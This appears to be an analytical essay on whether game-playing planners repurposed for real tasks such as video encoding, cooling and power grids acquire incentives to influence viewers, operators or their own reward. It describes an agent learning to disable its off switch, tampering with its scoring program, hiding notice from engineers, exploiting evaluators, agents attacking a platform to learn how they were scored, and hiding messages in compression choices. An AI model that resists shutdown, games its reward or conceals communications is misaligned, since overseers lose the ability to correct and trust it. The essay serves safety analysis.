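For MuZero-RC, the path to the reward is

compression levels → encoded frames → PSNR and bitrate → reward

Another arrow runs from the encoded frames to the viewers, but none runs from the viewers to the reward. The encoder calculates the score as soon as it finishes the clip, whether or not anyone watches it. MuZero-RC therefore has no instrumental control incentive on viewers.

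Suppose that a one-minute video has a fixed budget of bits, and that the reward is simply PSNR. The agent can spread the bits evenly or make the first half sharper at the expense of the second:

| Choice | PSNR | Viewers who stay for the second half | Average watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the bits evenly | 38.0 dB | 60% | 48 seconds |
| Sharpen the first half | 37.5 dB | 80% | 54 seconds |

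The agent's best choice is to spread the bits evenly. To test whether it has an incentive to influence viewers, we can keep that video the same and imagine that viewers react as they would to the video with the sharper start. More of them would stay, but PSNR would still be 38.0 dB, so the agent would gain nothing from their reaction.

The time horizon also matters for safety. In MuZero-RC's actual reward, each attempt changes the moving average that later attempts at the same clip have to beat. An agent that planned across attempts could deliberately do badly once to lower the average, then win many times by improving a little each time. MuZero-RC's training creates no incentive to do this, because it credits the choices in each attempt only with that attempt's result.

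### What if the reward were watch time?

Now suppose that YouTube rewarded the same agent for the time people spend watching. The learning rule, the search, the observations and the 256 actions could all stay the same, but the path would become

compression levels → encoded frames → viewers → watch time → reward

In the example, the agent would now sharpen the first half and earn 54 seconds. If viewers reacted to that video as they do to the evenly encoded one, the agent would earn only 48. The agent has an incentive to control whether people stay, but no new way to influence them.

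A sharper start is a fairly harmless trick, and rewarding watch time might even have prevented the trouble with slideshows, since people who can't read a blurred slide may stop watching. But it would also favor anything else that kept people watching, including things they would later regret. The learned model would change too, because MuZero trains it to capture whatever helps predict the reward. The same code that had learned how an encoder behaves would start to learn how viewers behave.

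If the reward had a longer horizon, such as watch time over the following month, the agent's choices could affect it through people's habits as well as their reaction to one video.

Everitt and his coauthors analyze a similar problem in a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. YouTube's equivalent would be a reward for predicted watch time.

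*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies a weakness in this solution. Engineers commonly build such a model from records of users' past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the model and the policy trained with it. The system would still adapt to its own influence on people, even though the original diagram shows no path through them. Everitt and his coauthors had warned that the model must not include the effect of earlier posts on a user's opinions, but the diagram alone doesn't show whether engineers have followed that advice.

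VMAF, a measure of video quality based on viewers' ratings, also depends on how people react. That is less worrying because viewers are judging picture quality, which engineers want to improve anyway.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose the more general remedy of training an agent only on the reward it earns along acceptable paths. For each action, a program estimates what the reward would have been if the people involved had behaved as they would after some default action. If watch time were the only reward, the agent would have nothing to learn from, because every path to that reward runs through viewers. The method could work if the reward also included the encoder's own score.

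### What if the agent had more actions?

Engineers can also keep the old reward and give the agent more decisions to make. Mandhane and his coauthors suggest that their method could be used to choose how to divide each video frame into blocks and which frames to use as references. These choices affect the score only through the encoder, so they would give the agent no new incentive to control anything outside the encoder.

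Letting the agent filter video before encoding it would be riskier. Suppose the agent could blur the video, and the encoder calculated PSNR by comparing the result with the blurred copy. Blurred video is easy to compress, so the score would rise as the picture got worse.

The change would be much bigger if the agent could run commands on the server. It could then alter the program that calculates the score, the stored averages and the target bitrate, all of which affect the reward. Engineers who noticed the changes would probably undo them, which would lower the reward again. The engineers would therefore also be on the causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, and the agent could gain by keeping them from noticing. Everitt and his coauthors interpret in the same way the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known worry that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective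 or its human overseer to obtain reward.

| Reward | Actions | What joins the path |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's score | Compression levels | (the original agent) |
| Encoder's score | Also blocks and reference frames | More of the encoder |
| Encoder's score | Also blurring the original | The copy used for comparison |
| Encoder's score | Also commands on the server | The scoring program, and possibly the engineers |
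| Watch time | Compression levels | Viewers |
| Watch time | Also choosing the next video | Viewers, by a much stronger route |

A new reward can make the agent benefit from an effect it already had, and new actions can let it influence more of what determines the reward. The last row combines both changes, which would make the agent a recommendation system. If it could choose the next video but still earned the encoder's score, it might favor videos that are easy to compress, but its reward would not depend on who watched them. If it were rewarded for watch time but could choose only compression levels, it could influence viewers only through picture quality.

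### Harm without an incentive

An agent can also harm people when it has nothing to gain from doing so. Everitt and his coauthors note that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. Every optimal policy may affect something in the same way, even if that thing has no influence on the reward.

MuZero-RC gave slideshows too few bits, which worsened the picture for viewers even though its reward did not depend on them. If the PSNR formula caused this, any controller that scored well on the formula would have treated viewers the same way. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a broader category, the "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence helps it earn reward or is only a side effect.

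Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if accidents are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and his coauthors call a part of the world "stable" if it stands up well to actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles or even uses it as a mallet. Viewers are fairly stable with respect to compression, since a blurry frame annoys them but rarely does lasting damage. A power grid is much less stable, because one badly chosen switching action can start a cascade of overloads, whatever the reason for the action.

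An agent with no reason to influence something may also have no reason to leave it alone. MuZero-RC gains nothing by bothering viewers, but its reward doesn't lead it to protect them either. YouTube protects them with hand-written rules for slideshows. Similarly, 59 rules limit a cooling agent's settings in the trials by Luo and colleagues. Such rules work whether the harm would be a side effect or a way to earn reward, as long as somebody has thought of it.

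It can be hard to tell which kind of harm is involved. The cooling agent is rewarded for lower energy use, and people's discomfort might contribute to that reward even though the two seem unrelated, because a room needs less cooling if people leave it when it is too warm. This effect was probably unimportant for that agent, whose networks looked only 15 minutes ahead, but an agent that planned a whole day could make more use of it. A diagram without an arrow from discomfort to energy use would wrongly rule out the incentive, and Everitt and his coauthors acknowledge that their method requires people to know the causes and effects in advance.

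### Is the agent the trained controller or the training process?

This assumes that part of the system responds to incentives. Kenton and his coauthors define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

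The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse learns to go right. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse try repeatedly, it learns to go left. The mouse passes the test because its policy depends on where its actions lead. It needs the repeated trials because it can't adapt to a change it has had no chance to learn about.

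A thermostat alone fails the test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and his coauthors likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, while the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

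Mandhane and colleagues tested MuZero-RC as a trained policy with the search switched off. The policy reacts to each frame, but the rule it follows is fixed. Suppose an engineer reversed the encoder's scale, so that a higher compression level kept more detail instead of less. When the file began to get too big, the policy would probably raise the level, as it had learned to do, and make the file even bigger. If the engineers retrained it with the reversed scale, it would learn the opposite rule.

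Search doesn't necessarily change the answer:

| Controller in use | After someone reverses the effect of its actions | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no search | Keeps following its old rule | No |
| Search in a fixed learned model | Plans with outdated predictions | No |
| Search with the true rules, after engineers update them | Finds different moves at once, though its policy and value estimates are out of date | Partly |
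| Learning continues in use | Learns the new effects from experience | Yes, after enough data |

A MuZero-style agent with fixed weights can search thousands of possible futures and still fail the test, because it predicts them all with a model of the environment it was trained on. The cooling agent passes because it kept learning from the buildings it controlled.

A fixed controller can fail the test and still be unsafe. Kenton and his coauthors stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If YouTube trained MuZero-RC on watch time and then switched off both search and learning, the policy would still contain every trick that had kept people watching during training. It couldn't discover new ones, so pre-release tests would remain informative as long as its videos and viewers stayed much the same. A controller that keeps learning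 may behave differently a month after it passes its tests.

The answer can also depend on how much of the program one includes. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. The critic gains only by predicting accurately, and the actor only by choosing what the critic rates highly. A diagram that treated the critic as the only agent would show no incentive to influence the outside world, yet the two together act to increase the reward. The same mistake is possible with MuZero, whose value function learns only to match results and whose policy learns only to match the search's visit counts, so one has to look for incentives in the program as a whole.

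The system as a whole may even include the company. Suppose that YouTube trained several controllers on PSNR, tested each on the public, and kept the one that led to the most watch time. Viewers would not affect any controller's reward, but their behavior would affect which controller YouTube kept, so the overall process would adapt to them. This selection would be far weaker than training on watch time directly, because engineers might compare a handful of controllers in a year, while MuZero-RC was scored on more than two million attempts in 15 hours of training.

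## Was the game player safe because it was narrow or because it could do little?

AlphaZero was harmless both because it could do little and because it was narrow, and each limit prevented a different danger. It could only choose moves in a game, so its mistakes couldn't damage anything. It also had no information about the world outside the game, so it could not have planned to gain wider control. When engineers give such a program a real-world task, they usually give it more power to affect things but leave it narrow. It could then cause serious accidents, but it would still be very unlikely to plan an escape from its operators' control.

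### Four explanations and what they predict

There are at least four possible explanations of AlphaZero's harmlessness, and they lead to different predictions about repointing.

| Why AlphaZero is harmless | What repointing should change | What would make it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It knows only its game | Very little, if the new task is also narrow | Broad knowledge of the world |
| It can only make legal moves | Little if it sets compression levels, a lot if it switches power lines | Actions with serious effects |
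| It isn't capable enough | Very little at first | A bigger network and more search, even in the same task |
| It isn't really an agent | Nothing, as long as people decide how to use its output | Letting it act without approval |

EnliteAI's power-grid agent counts against the view that narrow knowledge is enough to make an agent safe. It had information only about the grid, yet a few of its planned actions could have started a blackout on a real one. Narrow knowledge can even make accidents more likely, because an agent that has no information about which lines supply hospitals can't give those lines extra protection.

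The classic arguments about AI risk concern a different danger, in which a program resists its operators or takes resources from other people.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the reasoning for a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players:

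1. An unplugged robot wins no more games.
2. The robot can therefore expect more wins if it prevents people from unplugging it.
3. If it expects its builder to keep trying, it does best to stop the builder permanently.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against murder.

The robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It would resist attempts to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the point about switching off in one sentence, which Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily explained to his friends.

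The argument holds for the robot he describes. Suppose it expects to win 9,000 more games and would lose nine of those wins by spending a day on resistance. If that day raises its chance of staying switched on by one percentage point, it gains about 90 wins on average, so even a plan with little chance of working is worth trying.

But the argument assumes several abilities that AlphaZero lacks:

| What the chess robot needs | What AlphaZero has |
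|---|---|
| Information about its plug and the people near it | Board positions |
| A way to predict being switched off | The rules of chess, in which every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw |
| A reward that counts future games | The result of the current game |
| Actions that could stop somebody | Legal moves |
| Access to its own code | Network weights that only the training program changes |

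Even if AlphaZero had a camera and a robot arm, its training would give it no incentive to avoid being switched off between games, because its reward depends only on game results. MuZero learns its model from experience, so it could in principle learn to predict a shutdown, but only if shutdowns appeared in its training data and affected its score.

Omohundro was describing sufficiently powerful systems, which he expected to acquire the missing abilities by improving themselves. AlphaZero cannot acquire these abilities through training, because training changes the network's weights but leaves the inputs, the available moves and the reward as the engineers set them.

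*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes the more general objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space people defined for it, so no amount of computing power could lead it to look for strategies outside chess. The post accepts that a wider search space would change the answer. If somebody taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, it says, nobody should be surprised when the drone killed its opponent. The objection is right about AlphaZero, but applying such a program to a real-world problem means replacing its search space, so the drone example matters more here.

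### A chess program with an off switch

A very small addition to the game would produce something like Omohundro's robot. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of stopping the game on every turn, and the engineers count a stopped game as a loss. They also add a move that disables the operator's switch but wastes a turn.

Suppose AlphaZero has 40 turns left and would win 90% of the time if it were never switched off. If it has a 1% chance of being switched off each turn, its chance of reaching the end is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.67, or about 60%. If using a turn to disable the switch lowers its chance from 90% to 85%, it does much better by disabling the switch. It would learn this move the same way it learns to castle, without any knowledge of people or electricity.

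Now suppose that the engineers discard interrupted games instead of counting them as losses. AlphaZero would learn to leave the switch alone, because it would win 90% of the remaining games that way and only 85% if it disabled the switch. It has the same knowledge and available actions as before, and only the scoring of interruptions has changed.

AlphaZero could also learn to acquire resources if that were one of its moves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out in about 1990 that the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a program to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. AlphaZero's engineers fixed how much it searched, but a version that could choose to search longer without penalty would probably learn to do so every time.

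These examples are easy because a single move is enough. Breaking into another computer takes a long series of correct steps, and a program that learns only by trial and error would have to find them by luck. If it needed 20 commands in the right order and had 100 to choose from at each step, a random attempt would succeed once in 10⁴⁰ tries. Rewards for partial progress would make this easier, but there usually aren't any when breaking through a computer's defenses. The researchers who trained AlphaZero to design quantum circuits faced a milder version of this problem and had to supply easier practice targets.

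A language model is trained on text about computers and can propose sensible commands from the start. The actions available to an agent limit what it can do, and what it has learned affects which of the possible plans it is likely to find.

### Could a stronger AlphaGo work out where it is?

If AlphaZero is harmless only because it isn't capable enough, a much better version might find a way to act outside its game. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable AlphaGo that works out that it is in a computer. If that could happen, narrow training would be only a temporary protection.

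One reason to doubt it is Drexler's argument that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. He allows that clever inference can blur this limit somewhat, but nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

AlphaZero's training games contain only the rules and its own moves. The original AlphaGo was also trained on games between people, so its data contained some traces of human habits, but hardly anything about computers. Training also doesn't push either program to pick up such information, because it wouldn't help predict the winner.

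Even with 10 million rounds of search per move, KataGo still misunderstood ring-shaped groups, which are part of Go itself. Getting better at a task seems quite separate from learning about the world outside it, at least for programs of this kind. This doesn't rule out Russell's scenario, which involves a program far more capable than any that exists.

Applying a game-playing agent to a real-world problem weakens Drexler's protection because it changes the agent's inputs. A cooling agent's measurements could show when building managers override it, while a chess position contains no such information. The agent still wouldn't know what a manager is, but if overrides lowered its reward, it could learn to avoid the conditions that lead to them, just as AlphaZero could learn to disable the switch.

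### Can a strong planner remain a service?

Drexler argues more broadly that very capable AI can consist of services that perform limited tasks for people and then stop. He lists beating Go masters as one such service, along with translating languages and steering cars. He thinks strong optimization can make a service safer because it removes abilities the task doesn't need, just as a car built for racing can't carry a load of passengers.

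He also disputes how widely Omohundro's reasoning applies. Staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for goals that concern the distant future. A translation program has no goal beyond the current sentence, so doing either would be wasted effort. AlphaDev and MuZero-RC fit this description well, since AlphaDev's task ends with a short program and MuZero-RC's with a video clip.

According to Drexler, optimization tends to reduce risk when the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. Game-playing agents applied to real-world problems usually meet the first condition but often fail the second. For example, MuZero-RC's score didn't include effects on viewers, and the cooling agent's reward counted only energy. A limited task gives a planner little reason to seek control, but it doesn't prevent side effects.

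The prediction that optimization removes unneeded abilities has also held up poorly. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which covers medieval history as well as data center scheduling, because reusing a general model is easier than training a narrow one for each problem. Drexler expected some services to use broad knowledge, and argued that they could still be safe if their tasks were limited. AlphaEvolve's safety therefore depends more on the limits of its task and on where its programs run than on having a narrow model.

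Drexler himself warns about reinforcement learning, imagining a system that can read and write anywhere on the internet and is rewarded for the money that flows into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Unlike AlphaZero, this system can take a wide range of actions and has a goal with no natural end.

### Do tools turn into agents?

Another defense of AlphaZero-like programs is that they only give advice. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of a 2012 critique in which Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accuses an AI safety organization of neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky describes the difference as follows:

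- A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then shows the result to a person.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, which would let very capable AI remain a tool. EnliteAI's prototype assistant for grid operators separates the two in this way.

Even when a program is formally a tool that a person uses, it can make all the decisions. In AlphaGo's match in Seoul, a person placed each of the program's stones where it indicated.

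The writer Gwern replies to Karnofsky partly on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People want a finished job rather than advice about it, and waiting for approval is slow. If a person accounts for half the time of a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The delay would be much worse for MuZero-RC, which takes about 300 milliseconds to encode a frame, or 45 seconds for a 150-frame clip. Five seconds of human approval for each frame would add more than 12 minutes.

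The essay also argues that human checks lose their value as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Google's cooling system and Swissgrid's balancing program support the economic argument. Both at first only gave recommendations, which took operators too much time, and later versions acted directly. Software that reroutes power has mostly remained advisory, so people can resist the pressure to let software act directly when a mistake would be very expensive.

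Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose their own experience. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, but those games had no effect on the world. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev also learned by acting inside a game, then produced designs for people to check. A program can get the learning benefits of agency without controlling anything in the real world if its engineers have a good simulator. The cooling agent's engineers had no good simulator, so it had to practice on occupied buildings.

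*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend turning it into an agent, because if somebody asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, the AI is one of those resources. Like the other dangerous designs that a search might return, this recommendation could come only from a program that can produce plans, so the concern doesn't apply to AlphaTensor.

### Agency as a matter of degree

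In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A system can have more or less of each, and they avoid drawing a sharp line between tools and agents. Affordances are the actions available to a system and its power to change the world through them. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. Intelligence includes both knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

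A chess program is goal-directed by this definition because it ranks winning above losing. Responsible Intelligent Systems would object that only the program's designers have a goal. This disagreement has little practical importance because an overloaded power line fails in the same way whether or not the program that switched it counts as an agent.

| System | Affordances | Preferred outcome | Knowledge |
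|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Moves in a game | Winning | One game |
| MuZero-RC | 256 compression levels | A sharper picture within the bitrate | One video encoder |
| Cooling agent | 12 settings on real machines | Lower energy use | One building's cooling plant |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that an evaluator runs | A higher score | Broad, from Gemini |

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so severely limiting any one of them would prevent most escapes. They therefore expect narrow systems to be fairly safe, especially if their actions are also limited to a specialty such as driving. In their proposed non-agentic "Scientist AI", they would restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails. AlphaZero also had two limits, though by accident, since it had very little knowledge and very few affordances.

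Their rule covers loss of control, but accidents can happen with much simpler systems. A faulty timer can leave a building without heating even though it has no preferences and almost no knowledge. Limiting a planner's knowledge therefore does little to prevent accidents, while limiting its actions helps prevent both accidents and loss of control.

The paper also warns that several narrow systems might collude if their skills complemented one another, and that one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. AlphaEvolve already does a little of the latter by speeding up the training of later Gemini models, although engineers decide whether to use its code.

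### Have repointed planners sought wider control?

The documented failures are mostly errors in scoring or prediction, such as MuZero-RC's trouble with slideshows and the ways AlphaEvolve, a more distant relative, exploited its evaluators. Omohundro anticipated such exploits in a 2008 talk, where he described a robot that could achieve its goal of raising its internal count of wins without playing chess.

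None of these failures involved an attempt to get more computing power, wider permissions or freedom from human operators. This is only weak evidence that planners repurposed from games won't make such attempts, because their engineers were measuring bitrates, running times and energy use, and most of the agents had no action that would have let them try. A program that can only choose compression levels could not make such an attempt even if its training had favored it.

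By contrast, OpenAI agents with broad access to computers attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, most often to learn how their own test was scored. Greenblatt reports this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's agents had a larger action space than MuZero-RC, but they also had far broader knowledge, because they were language models that understood passwords, servers and tests. They couldn't have attacked anyone if they had only been able to choose compression levels, and MuZero-RC would almost certainly not have found a working attack even if it had been able to run commands. The agents could also exchange messages, and their task was to break into software, which no game-playing planner applied to a real-world problem has had to do.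 The incident shows that broad knowledge and broad access can be dangerous together, but not how much each contributed.

An experiment could separate them by testing all four combinations on an isolated network:

| | Few actions | Many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow knowledge | MuZero-RC | A planner that learns from scratch to use a command line |
| Broad knowledge | A language model that can only set compression levels | A language model with a command line |

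All four agents would need the same reward and a similar amount of practice. The planner with a command line would probably delete files and crash programs long before it found a useful attack. That would be evidence that an agent can cause accidents just by having many actions available, but also needs knowledge to seek control.

The language model that set compression levels could do much less damage, but it could still do a little. Each frame's choice among 256 levels can carry eight bits, enough for one character, so a 150-frame clip could hide a 150-character message. AlphaZero's moves could also carry a message, but AlphaZero had not been trained on any language in which to write one.
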